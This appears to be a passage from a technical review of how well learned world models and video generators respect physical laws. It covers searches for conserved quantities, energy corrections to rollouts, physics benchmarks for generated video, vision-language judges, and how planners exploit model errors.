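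When no formula for the energy is available, as in the latent space of a video model, a checker can try to learn an invariant from data. Bukowski and colleagues train a network $f$ that maps a state to a single number. With $s_{i,t}$ for the state of trajectory $i$ at step $t$, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,t}\left(f(s_{i,t+1}) - f(s_{i,t})\right)^2 + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \varepsilon - \operatorname{Var}_i[f(s_{i,0})]\right).$$

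The first term penalizes changes in $f$ along a trajectory. A network that always outputs the same number would satisfy it, so the second term requires the output to vary by a minimum amount $\varepsilon$ between trajectories. An optional third term compares $f$ with the true energy at the first state of each trajectory, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. This is a weak label because it covers only the starting states and doesn't fix the unit or zero point of $f$.

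With the label, the $R^2$ between the learned quantity and the true energy was at least 0.996 on all three systems. ($R^2$ is the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear function of the other explains.) Without the label, $R^2$ was 0.71 for the projectile, 0.0006 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring.

Bukowski and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss, which many conserved quantities satisfy besides the energy. But the projectile gave the best match, even though it has more independent invariants than the other two systems, including its horizontal velocity. For the spring and the swinging pendulum, every continuous invariant is a function of the energy, though some of these functions, such as one that rises and then falls, would still have a low $R^2$.

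Another possible explanation is that the loss compares only neighboring states. Suppose that $f$ outputs the position of the mass on the spring. The mean squared change in position over 0.005 seconds is only 0.025% of its variance, so position nearly satisfies the loss even though it is not conserved. Its correlation with energy is zero, because the spring has the same energy when stretched and when compressed by the same amount. Bukowski and colleagues report only the $R^2$ for these networks, which isn't enough to determine what they learned.

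Even with the label, training can stop too early. After short training on the pendulum, a version of $f$ built from simple polynomial and trigonometric terms reached an $R^2$ of 0.78 because it had learned mostly the kinetic energy. It reached 0.9998 with more data and twice as many epochs. All these results come from one training run per condition.

*ConCerNet* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) had already used a loss that avoids the problem with neighboring states. It divides the squared differences in the learned quantity between all points of the same trajectory by those between points of all trajectories. Position would score badly because, even over half a period of the spring, its variance within a trajectory is about 60% of its total variance, compared with zero for energy. The quantity learned without any energy labels matched the spring's energy with an $R^2$ of 0.997, averaged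 over five runs.

Wiemann and Melchior (2026), in *Data-driven Discovery of Lie Symmetries and First Integrals with Latent ODEs*, use the fact that the gradient of an invariant is always perpendicular to the motion. They train a network $H$ to minimize the squared cosine of the angle between its gradient and the predicted motion, so the length of the time step doesn't matter. On six systems, the rank correlation between the learned and true invariants was at least 0.978. It was 0.995 for a pendulum seen only in images of 32 by 32 pixels. It helps that the method favors circular latent orbits traversed at constant speed, which suits periodic motion. As expected, the learned invariant varied less on new pendulum data (1.6 times the noise floor) than on a damped pendulum (13 times).

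An energy label is unnecessary on simple systems if the loss is well chosen. When a system has several invariants, it is harder to tell what a method has found, because any combination of conserved quantities is also conserved. For a planet orbiting a star, Zhang and colleagues' learned quantity matched the angular momentum with an $R^2$ of 0.994 and the energy with 0.858. When they let the network output two quantities, the two tended to differ only in scale and offset. A check on a combination is still valid, but it misses rollouts that violate the individual conservation laws while conserving the combination.

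A search can also return an invariant where none exists. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, points out that chaotic systems can produce quantities that look nearly constant. Ray's method repeats the search ten times, then accepts a quantity only if it varies little within trajectories and enough between them. It found an invariant in each of the four systems that have one, and in none of the five that Ray classes as lacking one. But Ray chose the kinds of formula to suit each system, such as logarithms for a predator-prey model, so the method benefited from prior knowledge of the systems.

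### Searching a frozen Dreamer for energy

Richard Bao's *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* applies a search of this kind to a latent world model. Bao trained three copies of the DreamerV3 world model, without a policy, on 204 six-second video clips of the Gymnasium pendulum swinging with no motor torque. He then froze the models and analyzed another 52 clips.

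For the search, each model receives a clip frame by frame, and Bao records its latent state at every frame. The 12 directions in which the latent state varies most give a vector $z$ of 12 numbers. Multiplying up to four of these numbers together, with repeats allowed, gives 1,819 different terms $\varphi(z)$. A candidate invariant is a weighted sum of them, $C(z) = a^\top \varphi(z)$, and its score is

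$$\frac{\text{mean variance of } C \text{ within a clip}}{\text{total variance of } C} = \frac{a^\top W a}{a^\top T a},$$

where $W$ and $T$ are the covariance matrices of the terms within clips and overall. The score is zero for a quantity that stays constant during each clip but differs between clips. It is near one for a quantity that varies as much within a clip as across the whole dataset.

Finding the weights with the lowest score requires no gradual training. They solve the generalized eigenvalue problem

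$$W a = \lambda T a ,$$

in which each solution $a$ defines a candidate and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the score. One calculation therefore ranks all the solutions from most to least conserved.

The ranking can't distinguish the energy from equally constant quantities such as its square. Bao therefore takes the top eight solutions and looks for a combination $C$ of them that could generate the model's motion as energy does in Hamiltonian mechanics. The condition is $F \approx B \nabla C$, where $F$ is the change the model predicts for one step and $B$ is an antisymmetric matrix ($B^\top = -B$). Motion of this form never changes $C$, because $\nabla C^\top B \nabla C = 0$. The extra step mostly made the results more consistent between models, since conservation alone recovered the energy nearly as well.

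The search uses no angles, speeds or energies. Bao later compared the result with the pendulum's energy and found correlations of 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bao got correlations from 0.17 to 0.91, four of them above 0.7, when running the same search on six DreamerV3 networks with random weights. Even a random network preserves some information about angle and speed, and for a free pendulum, almost any quantity that is constant within clips and differs between them must track the energy. The clearer effect of training was that all three trained models gave nearly the same result.

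The control with damping is more convincing. A damped pendulum has no continuous invariant except a constant, so a sound search should find nothing. On three models trained on damped motion, the best candidates scored 0.983 to 0.994 on held-out data, compared with 0.003 to 0.012 for models trained on undamped motion. Bao kept the damping mild because strong damping brings every clip close to rest and makes many quantities look constant.

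A network can encode a system's energy without using it to make predictions. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and could read the energy from its internal activations with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then replaced the component that carried the energy with its value from a different state, and the prediction did not follow the substituted energy (correlation −0.01). The position and velocity already determine the next state, so the network doesn't need the energy. Testing whether an invariant matters for longer rollouts requires a different experiment that holds the invariant constant and measures the error.

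### Projecting rollouts back to a level set

ConCerNet does this by correcting the predicted rate of change $\hat{f}$. If $g$ is the gradient of the learned invariant, the corrected rate is

$$\tilde{f} = \hat{f} - \frac{g^\top \hat{f}}{g^\top g}\, g ,$$

which removes the part of the motion that would change the invariant. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) still uses this projection, in a form that handles several invariants at once. It keeps the invariants exactly constant in continuous time. A computer advances in finite steps, and *FINDE* (2022) has a version that projects the whole step. That version usually stayed accurate for much longer than the continuous one, although the numerical errors were already negligible beside the model's own.

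On the spring, ConCerNet's projection cut the violation of energy conservation from 0.012 to 0.00014, a factor of 86. The mean squared error fell only from 0.022 to 0.0092, a factor of 2.4. Most of the remaining error must therefore lie along the energy level set, where an energy correction can't reduce it. For the orbiting planet, the error fell by a factor of 5.7 and the violation by only a factor of 3. One possible reason is that an orbit's period depends on its size, so an error in the invariants also causes a timing error, which doesn't happen with a spring.

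Correcting errors along the level set would require another constant, the starting phase of the motion. In a system with one coordinate, the energy and the starting phase determine the trajectory. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) trains an encoder to turn observations and their times into constants of the motion. For the median trajectory, the encoder's outputs stayed constant to within 2 to 12% of the size of the observed motion, which is still rather imprecise.

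Bao corrects the latent state instead of the rate. After each imagined step, the state moves back toward the level set on which the rollout began:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \alpha\, \frac{C(z) - C_0}{g^\top g}\, g ,$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of $C$ at $z$, and $C_0$ is the value of $C$ at the start. With $\alpha = 1$, this would restore $C_0$ exactly if $C$ were linear. Bao tried values up to 0.4 and measured the error in the pixels over 50 imagined steps, or 2.5 seconds.

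At $\alpha = 0.4$, the correction reduced the error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Bao had fitted $C$ on the same 52 clips, so the gain on new clips might be smaller. Bao also replaced $C$ with 20 random polynomials of the same norm, which gives 60 tests on the three models, and the median change was a 53.9% increase in error. This control shows that pulling on the latent state doesn't help by itself, but it is rather easy to beat, because a random polynomial is not constant along the true motion and holding it constant pushes the rollout off course.

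In one of the three models, seven of the 20 random polynomials also reduced the error, so the benefit was not specific to the learned invariant. The best random polynomial reduced the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the invariant. Bao has no explanation for this. In the other two models, no random polynomial reduced the error.

Bukowski and colleagues used the same formula with $\alpha = 1$, applied to the physical state and a learned energy. Their table shows the energy variation that remained after this correction. This does not contradict Bao's result, because the two experiments measured different things. Bao compared pixel errors with and without the correction. Bukowski and colleagues compared the energy of corrected rollouts with that of true trajectories. They did not report any uncorrected rollouts, so we cannot tell how much their correction helped, if at all.

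They attribute the remaining variation to the softness of the correction and to errors that build up over many steps. This seems doubtful for the pendulum, because the correction is always toward the starting value and so also removes drift left over from earlier steps. If a state is 0.02 away from the level set of an accurately known energy, one correction leaves an energy error of at most about 0.002, well below the 0.023 they measured.

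A more likely cause is error in the learned energy. Its $R^2$ of 0.9999 still allows a mismatch of 1% of the spread in energy. If the starting states are uniformly distributed over the ranges used, that spread is about 3.3, so the mismatch is about 0.03. The correction could hold the learned energy almost constant while the true energy varied by the observed amount. Repeating the experiment with the exact energy formula would show whether this is the cause.

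Bao's gain is probably small because correcting the energy does not move the pendulum to the right point of its swing, so the image can still be wrong. ConCerNet's spring kept most of its error for the same reason. The correction also leaves the rest of the latent state unchanged. The low value of $\alpha$ matters little, because if the model adds a drift $d$ at every step and the correction removes 40% of the total each time, the energy error levels off at $1.5d$.

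### A change in friction

Checking an invariant also doesn't test how a model responds when the physical conditions change. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* found that conserving energy made long rollouts stable but didn't let a model predict motion under an altered law.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the response to friction in a DreamerV3 agent that had learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. They used their imagined Kinematic-Consistency Error (iKCE), which compares predicted states with simple extrapolation. They varied ground friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value and measured the body's vertical motion over 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds. At the lowest friction the agent's reward fell from about 650 to about 200, so the real motion clearly changed.

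A tenfold increase in friction lowered iKCE by about 40% in the true simulation but by only about 2% in the model's rollouts, which is indistinguishable from no change. Two further training runs gave similar results. The model's iKCE did change when Schäfer and colleagues added noise to the joint angles, so the measure was not simply insensitive.

These models had trained at only one level of friction, so they could not learn its effect. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another model on the full range of friction levels. Its iKCE still showed no clear response. It fell by 6% when friction increased tenfold, compared with 23% in the true simulation, but the uncertainty was large enough that the two responses may not differ.

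They conclude that world models extrapolate motion without representing the forces that cause it. The friction test is weak evidence for this because each rollout started from only five observations, covering an eighth of a second and less than one stride. If the feet don't slip in that time, the observations contain no information about friction, and even a perfect model could only predict motion for a typical surface. The timing of the errors is stronger evidence. In the true simulation, iKCE spikes sharply when a foot strikes the ground. In the model's rollouts, it jumps in the first step or two and then follows a smooth curve, which suggests that the model misses the contacts even at normal friction.

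### Beyond the free pendulum

Apart from the walker, most of these systems have one coordinate, no motor and no contacts. Their energy is unusually informative because it determines the whole path, leaving only the position along it unknown. A pendulum's state has two dimensions, and an energy correction corrects one of them. For the four-legged robot with 18 coordinates, it would correct one of 36. If the motion is chaotic, the error along the energy level set can also soon become much larger than the error the correction removes.

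Contacts cause a different problem, because a correction toward the starting energy would restore the energy a ball loses at each bounce. Bao did not test contacts, several interacting objects or motor torques.

The correction would fail even on the pendulum if a motor drove it. To swing the Gymnasium pendulum from hanging at rest to standing upright, the motor has to raise its energy from −5 to 5. A correction that held the energy at −5 would keep the imagined pendulum hanging whatever the motor did, so a planner would find no way to complete the task. The target energy would have to change with the work done and the energy dissipated, and a search for constant quantities in video provides neither.

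## Measurements of physics in generated video

To check a generated video against a law of mechanics, researchers must estimate positions, velocities and sometimes energies from pixels, and each step adds error. They must do this without knowing the scale of the scene or the masses of the objects.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided most of these difficulties by using simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes. Their models predicted new scenes well within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data but failed outside it, even with larger models and more data. *Physics-IQ* (2025) compared generated continuations of 66 filmed scenarios with the real footage. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principia* that comparison with a single recording penalizes other physically possible outcomes. Several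 benchmarks from 2026 therefore test relationships that any correct video of the scene must satisfy.

The generators in these tests usually receive a first frame and a text description, so the results show whether the motion is plausible, not whether a model responds correctly to a robot's actions.

### Measuring a fall

Suppose a generated clip shows a falling tennis ball. Tracking software finds the ball's center in every frame, and a curve fitted to these positions gives its acceleration in pixels per frame squared. A real tennis ball is about 6.7 cm wide. If the ball is 40 pixels wide in the clip and the clip runs at 24 frames per second, normal gravity corresponds to about 10 pixels per frame squared.

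If the software measures 5 instead, the model may have halved gravity. But the clip would be correct if the ball were really 13.4 cm wide, or if the video showed the fall at 71% of normal speed. Depth adds to the uncertainty, because the same movement covers fewer pixels farther from the camera.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues get around this by putting two objects in the same scene. A fall from rest through a height $h$ takes a time $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, so two balls dropped from different heights must satisfy

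$$\frac{h_1}{h_2} = \left(\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^2 .$$

The strength of gravity, the size of a pixel and the duration of a frame all cancel if both balls are equally far from the camera.

The measurement starts with SAM 3, a program that outlines each ball and follows it through the clip. An impact counts when the ball's center has passed a ground threshold and its vertical velocity reverses. This gives a height in pixels and a time in frames for each ball. If the balls fall 400 and 200 pixels in 20 and 16 frames, the height ratio is 2 and the squared time ratio is 1.56. With these two numbers as $F_1$ and $F_2$, the score is

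$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|} = 0.88 .$$

Frames are a coarse unit of time, so an error of one frame in the shorter fall would change the squared ratio by 11% to 14%.

Principia applies the same idea to seven other phenomena. Two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time, for example, and the periods of two pendulums should have the ratio $\sqrt{l_1/l_2}$, where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are their lengths. Mass doesn't cancel for cubes hanging from springs, so Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimate the mass ratio from the cubes' side lengths, assuming equal density. A 5% error in one cube's side length therefore becomes a 16% error in its mass.

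The researchers tested the method on their own recordings of real experiments, which scored between 0.88 and 1.00 depending on the phenomenon. Artificial camera pans and zooms of up to 10% changed most scores by less than 0.05. The exception was the projectile test, where a 10% sideways pan cut the score from 1.00 to 0.42.

The six video generators did much worse on the 529 scenes. Wan2.2-14B came first with an average of 0.42, followed by Google's Omni with 0.41 and Veo 3.1 with 0.38. The other three scored between 0.15 and 0.21. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality.

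The average of 0.42 is probably low because many videos scored zero, the score for any video whose objects don't move in roughly the expected direction. In some clips, the balls hovered or the cylinders never rolled. The low average doesn't mean that a typical fall is badly timed, because the formula is lenient. If both balls landed at the same moment although one fell twice as far, the score would still be 0.67. For the formula alone to give 0.42, the two quantities would have to differ by a factor of almost four.

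The momentum test supports this reading. It only checks which of two blocks moves farther after being hit, so random guessing would score about 0.5, but no generator scored above 0.08. The averages therefore combine failures to carry out the experiment with failures to get its numbers right. Separate figures for the two would be more useful for judging how far to trust a fall that looks normal.

### Forty experiments

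Gao, Liu and colleagues extended the use of ratios to optics, fluids, heat and electromagnetism in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026). They wrote 40 tasks, generated a starting image for each, and had eight models each produce four videos per task, for a total of 1,280. In one task, a ball rolls without slipping, so its speed must equal its rotation rate times its radius. The software measures the speed in pixels per frame and the radius in pixels, so the unknown scales cancel.

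Ratios can still depend on whether the model followed the instructions. A projectile launched at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers. For a launch angle $\theta$, the ratio is $\tan\theta / 4$, so if the model was told to show a 45-degree launch but generated a physically correct throw at 50 degrees, the ratio would be 19% above the target.

For most errors $e$, the score is $1/(1 + |e|/a)$, where $a$ sets the tolerance. For the task that compares pendulum lengths, $a = 0.2$, so an error of 20% earns half the points. A vision-language model also rates from 0 to 100 how consistently the objects persist. This rating contributes 15% of the total and the physics score 85%, but the physics score counts only if the rating is at least 80.

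The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8 out of 100, and the weakest, CogVideoX1.5, averaged 18.8. The differences between tasks were even larger:

| Task | What should happen | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected vessels | The water stands equally high in all of them | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| Reflection of light | The ray leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 0 | 96.2 |
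| Pendulums of different mass | The periods are equal | 19.3 | 80.4 |
| Free fall | The distance grows with the square of the time | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | Momentum is conserved | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | The water level falls | 0 | 15.0 |

The ice task requires some reasoning about displacement. While the ice floats, it displaces enough water to support the stone's weight. Once the stone lies on the bottom, it displaces only its own volume of water, which is less. All eight models scored zero for physics on this task.

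The free-fall results are more worrying for using these models in robotics, because free fall is so common. Every free-fall video passed the consistency rating, which contributed 12 to 15 points to the total. The total averaged 26.6, so the physics score itself must have averaged only about 14 to 17 out of 100.

To check their software, Gao and colleagues ran it on 480 simple animations that followed the correct equations. The animations scored 97.5 on average, which rules out gross mistakes in the formulas. This result is weaker evidence of accuracy on generated videos, where objects blur, change shape or cast confusing shadows.

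### Reconstructing a crash

Ratios work for staged experiments, but a momentum check on a car crash needs the velocities of both vehicles. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrashTwin, a benchmark that reconstructs these velocities. Its software outlines both vehicles in every frame and joins the broken pieces of their tracks. One network estimates each vehicle's distance from the camera in meters, and another program calculates how the camera moved. Combining the two gives each vehicle's path over the ground. A Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous motion, then smooths the path and supplies the velocities.

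The masses come from the simulator's records when the starting image is simulated. For real scenes, a vision-language model identifies the type of vehicle, and the software uses a typical mass. With $v_i^-$ and $v_i^+$ for the velocities before and after impact, the momentum residual is

$$J_p = \frac{\left\| \sum_i m_i v_i^+ - \sum_i m_i v_i^- \right\|}{\sum_i m_i \|v_i^-\|} .$$

Only the ratio of the masses matters, because a common factor cancels. A second residual covers angular momentum. A third counts gains in kinetic energy but not losses, because real crashes dissipate energy.

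Chen and colleagues measured how much error the reconstruction adds by running it on simulated crashes. The simulator's data gave an average momentum residual of 0.08 and no energy gain. From videos of the same crashes, the reconstruction gave a momentum residual of 0.27 and an energy gain of 21%. The vehicles approached at about 7 to 14 meters per second, and the reconstruction's speed estimates were off by an average of 4.1 meters per second. A residual of 0.27 in a single generated crash is therefore not evidence against the model.

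Averages over hundreds of clips are more informative if the tracking error is similar for every model. The error may differ between models, because vehicles that blur or deform are harder to track.

The timing of the impact is also rough. The software registers contact when the centers of two vehicles come within 1.2 times the sum of their radii, where each radius is half the diagonal of the vehicle's bounding box. For two cars 4.5 meters long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, that distance is 6.1 meters. If one drives squarely into the other's side, their centers are only about 3.2 meters apart when they touch. At 10 meters per second, the moving car takes 0.29 seconds to cover the remaining distance if the other is stationary. The check covers only the 0.25 seconds after the registered impact, so it could miss the crash and register momentum as conserved.

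Among the eight models on the leaderboard, the average momentum residual ranges from 0.68 for Cosmos-Predict2-14B to 0.96 for SkyReel-1.3B, compared with 0.31 for the reference crashes. Clips without a detected collision receive a fixed 1.0 on all three residuals. These penalties could explain nearly all of the gap between the models and the reference crashes, so the gap is not clear evidence of a severe failure to conserve momentum.

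If the collisions in the Cosmos videos were as good as the reference crashes, the model's momentum score would imply that 54% of its clips had no collision, its angular momentum score 56%, and its energy score 47%. For SkyReel, the figures are 94%, 93% and 93%. The close agreement among each model's three figures suggests that the leaderboard mostly ranks models by how often they produce a crash. A correction for tire friction fits this explanation. It lowered the momentum score by 0.12 for Cosmos but by only 0.01 for SkyReel, which would have few crashes to correct.

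*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools for a wider range of properties. It rates six models on 600 scenes, both with and without a starting image. Of the 25 physical ratings, software computes 17 from measurements, a vision-language model assigns four, and the other four combine both methods. Scores range from 18.7 to 30.0 out of 100 for mechanics and conservation laws, 35.8 to 52.6 for geometry, and 48.0 to 60.7 for motion and persistence. The team chose the thresholds manually when turning measurements into scores, so the gap between categories may partly reflect stricter thresholds for mechanics. Comparing models within one category is safer than comparing scores across categories.

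### What people notice

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) relied on human viewers. They selected 2,486 real clips of clearly visible physical processes, such as pouring or cutting, and had five models generate a new version of each from its first frame and a caption. Two annotators with science or engineering degrees examined each generated video, and a third settled disagreements.

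The expert annotators found at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person videos. By model, the rates ranged from 74% (Kling 2.5) to 93% (Hailuo 2.3) in third person and from 84% (Wan 2.2) to 98% (Veo 3.1 Fast) in first person. These rates are for demanding scenes, judged by trained annotators who could replay the videos in slow motion. The annotators reviewed only generated videos, so we don't know how often they would have reported a glitch in real footage.

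A separate test with 16 untrained viewers did include real clips. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the generated clips for their clear glitches, so a perfect viewer would have rated all of the real clips and none of the generated ones as realistic. The actual gap between the two rates was 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips and 48 to 62 for first-person clips. Ordinary viewers notice some visible errors but miss many.

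In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 annotators to rate 2,000 videos from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5 for 13 physical laws. They kept the ratings of 352 annotators after quality checks. Each prompt includes the expected outcome, such as a rolling ball falling off the edge of a table, to avoid ambiguous scenes. Veo 3.1 and the larger Wan2.2 model tied for the highest score, 3.28. Average scores across the models were 2.79 for solid objects, 3.08 for fluids and 3.24 for optics.

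When two annotators compared the same pair of videos, they agreed on which was better in 73% of cases, excluding ties. But when Lin and colleagues split the annotators into random halves, the two halves' rankings of the models had an average rank correlation of 0.93. Human ratings can therefore rank models quite reliably, even though one person's judgment of a single rollout is uncertain.

People are also bad at detecting small quantitative errors. Few viewers would notice a pendulum that swings 5% too fast, like the spring model Fast in an earlier section. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements put pairs of videos in the same order as a human annotator in 52% of cases, while human annotators agreed with each other in 57%, with ties counted as a third possible answer. Some of the disagreement between software and people may come from errors that only the software can detect.

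### Robots and the objects they handle

In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 761 generated videos of robot tasks for five types of violation. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among five generators.

| Violation | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid parts of the robot bend or stretch | 55.6% (HunyuanVideo 1.5) | 91.7% (Cosmos 2.5) |
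| An object moves without plausible contact | 19.7% (Cosmos3 Nano) | 80.5% (Wan2.2 5B) |
| A rigid object changes its shape or appearance | 23.7% (Cosmos3 Nano) | 57.6% (Wan2.2 5B) |
| An object duplicates, vanishes or appears from nowhere | 12.6% (Cosmos3 Nano) | 56.2% (Wan2.2 5B) |
| An object passes through or into a solid | 10.5% (Cosmos3 Nano) | 53.1% (Wan2.2 5B) |

Deformation of the robot was the most common violation for every generator. It may also be the easiest to detect automatically, because the lengths of the robot's links are known. Yang and colleagues detect it by finding the rotation and shift that best match a link's points in one frame to the same points in a later frame. They then divide any remaining mismatch by the link's length to measure how far the link has bent or stretched.

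In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on 300 robot tasks. They scored the models with WorldPhyReward, a vision-language model they trained on human ratings. It gives a yes or no on six physical criteria and on whether the video follows the instruction. Kling 3.0 scored highest with 6.60 out of 7, followed by MiniMax H3 with 6.56 and Seedance 2.0 with 6.55.

All 13 models had their two lowest scores on contact causality (objects respond only to real contact) and on support and motion (nothing hovers, or stops without a cause). The two scores differ by at most 0.007 for every model, so WorldPhyReward seems to measure almost the same thing with both. Its agreement with human raters was also lowest on these two criteria, at 70% and 66%. The low scores are plausible, since models also do poorly on contact in the other benchmarks, but how far they fall below the scores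 on the other criteria is uncertain.

WorldPhy and RoboProbe report very different results for the same generators. For HunyuanVideo 1.5, WorldPhyReward accepted the connections and joints in 95% of videos and the shapes and materials in 85%, while the RoboProbe annotators found a deformed robot in 56% of videos. The tasks and definitions differ, but the gap is large enough that it is risky to treat either paper's figures as the rate at which a model breaks physical laws.

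Across these benchmarks, the most frequent visible problems are objects or robots that change shape, appear or disappear, and objects that move without a proper cause. Interpenetration is less common, at least in robot scenes. Momentum exchange in collisions scores worst among the measured quantities. A check limited to energy and momentum would miss many of the visible failures, and it may be impossible to compute when an object changes shape or identity.

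### Vision-language models as judges

Human annotation is slow, so many benchmarks use vision-language models to score videos. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested four such models on real recordings and on simulated videos, some of which broke a physical relation, for example by making the longer of two pendulums swing faster. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right about two thirds of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 90% on springs to 47% on rolling cylinders. The other three scored between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 55%.

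This test is hard because the simulated videos look normal and the judge has to compare times or distances. But judges also miss errors that people can see. In the Physion-Eval test with clear glitches, Gemini 3 Pro missed 74% of the flawed third-person videos and 90% of the first-person ones.

More recent judges do better on visible errors. Yang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen flawed video a worse score than a randomly chosen unflawed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gemini 4 Argon, which saw 16 frames of each video, averaged 0.83.

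Training a judge on human ratings helps, but the improvement depends on the measure. Lin and colleagues trained PhyJudge-9B on the PhyGround ratings and report a bias of 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bias here is the difference between the judge's average score and the human average. A judge that gave every video the human average would have no bias but couldn't distinguish good videos from bad ones. On the robot videos of Yang and colleagues, PhyJudge-9B reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.72 on the four types of violation it covers.

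WorldPhyReward matched 73.7% of the individual human ratings in its own test, where violations and satisfied criteria were about equally common. The best general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched 71.1%, and GPT-6 Astra matched 66.8%. Chu and colleagues also showed people 50 pairs of videos from generators not used for WorldPhyReward's training data, and WorldPhyReward picked the video people preferred in 38 pairs.

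In the 40 experiments, Gao and colleagues use Qwen3.6-27B for the consistency rating that decides whether a physics score counts. In the WorldPhy test, this model agreed with people on only 54% of ratings for the consistency of objects and robot arms, barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues give the model a separate prompt for each task, which may help, but some physics scores may still be counted or excluded because of errors in the consistency rating.

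RoboProbe combines a judge with geometric measurements. To find interpenetration, it reconstructs the surfaces in 3D, selects the frames in which an object might be passing through one, and shows them to Gemini. Selecting frames this way gave an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for evenly spaced frames, which can easily miss a penetration that may last only a few frames. On MiraBench, a set of robot videos with independent labels, the advantage for interpenetration was smaller, at 0.79 compared with 0.74 for evenly spaced frames.

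RoboProbe also shows how tracking errors produce wrong verdicts. A second program checks the object outlines before the software accepts a score. In the contact test, it repaired the outlines in 52 videos, which raised the AUROC on those videos from 0.79 to 0.92.

False alarms are still common. The five metrics flag between 8% and 18% of real demonstrations, which Yang and colleagues assume to be free of violations. For Cosmos3 Nano, the solidity metric flags 29.7% of videos, but the annotators found penetration in only 10.5%, so at least 65% of the flags must be false. Using the metric to discard rollouts would remove about two good ones for every bad one, although a different threshold could change that ratio.

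Some videos can't be measured, and benchmarks differ in how they handle them. Principia gives many of them a zero, and CrashTwin assigns the maximum residual when it finds no collision. Yang and colleagues excluded 95 videos from the deformation test because a different robot arm or a human hand performed the task. Excluding such videos makes a generator look better than it is, but giving them a fixed penalty counts a missing event as a violation of physical law. Reporting the share of measurable videos along with the residual for those videos would avoid both problems.

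### Newer models and possible causes

Newer generators produce fewer of the visible failures. In RoboProbe, the average rate of the five violations fell from 38% for Cosmos 2.5 to 28% for Cosmos3 Nano, although the newer model was tested on more tasks. The larger Wan2.2 model ranked first in Principia and tied for first in PhyGround, but ranked fifth of eight in the test by Gao and colleagues, well behind the recent Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3.

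Progress in mechanics is less clear. On PVBench, Wan2.2 scored higher than Wan2.1 for following text prompts (73.1 versus 64.8) but lower for mechanics and conservation (20.5 versus 24.8). Increasing model size also has mixed effects. Principia scores rose from 0.21 to 0.42 between the 5B and 14B versions of Wan2.2, but only from 0.15 to 0.20 between the 2B and 14B versions of Cosmos 2.5. Momentum scores fell slightly in both families.

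Zhang and colleagues suggest that the violations occur because the training loss leaves out physical laws and because internet videos contain many common motions and edited shots but few clean physical interactions. Kang and colleagues' results fit the second explanation, because outside the training range their models tended to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule.

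The first explanation may be especially important for contact. A collision occupies few pixels in few frames, so an error there adds little to a loss averaged over the whole video, even though the collision determines how the objects move afterward.

If a lack of suitable data is part of the cause, training on more collisions should help. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos-Predict2-2B on crash videos, with extra penalties for violating momentum and energy conservation, and its average momentum residual fell from 0.89 to 0.65. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the penalties. The model may also simply have learned to produce collisions more often. If its collisions matched the reference crashes on this measure, a drop from 84% to 49% in the share of clips without a collision would produce the same improvement.

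## What happens when planners and policies are optimized against an imperfect model

A world model's test error is usually an average over recorded trajectories, which were not chosen for their predicted results. A planner, however, chooses a trajectory because the model predicts a good result for it. That prediction may come from a good plan or from a model error that makes the plan look better than it is, and the predicted return alone doesn't show which. A planner that compares more plans finds more of these errors.

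### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would each earn a return of 10, using a model whose predictions are right on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which will be about 12.5, but that plan earns only 10. With 10,000 plans, the highest prediction will be about 13.9. The overestimate does no harm in this example because every plan is equally good.

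Optimizing against an imperfect model does harm when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose nine plans in ten resemble the training data and earn 10, and the model's errors in predicting their returns have a standard deviation of 1. The rest are unfamiliar and earn only 5, and the errors for them have a standard deviation of 5. The errors average zero for both kinds of plan.

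| Plans compared | Average predicted return of the chosen plan | Chance that the chosen plan is unfamiliar | Average actual return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11.7 | 10% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 | 99% | 5.0 |

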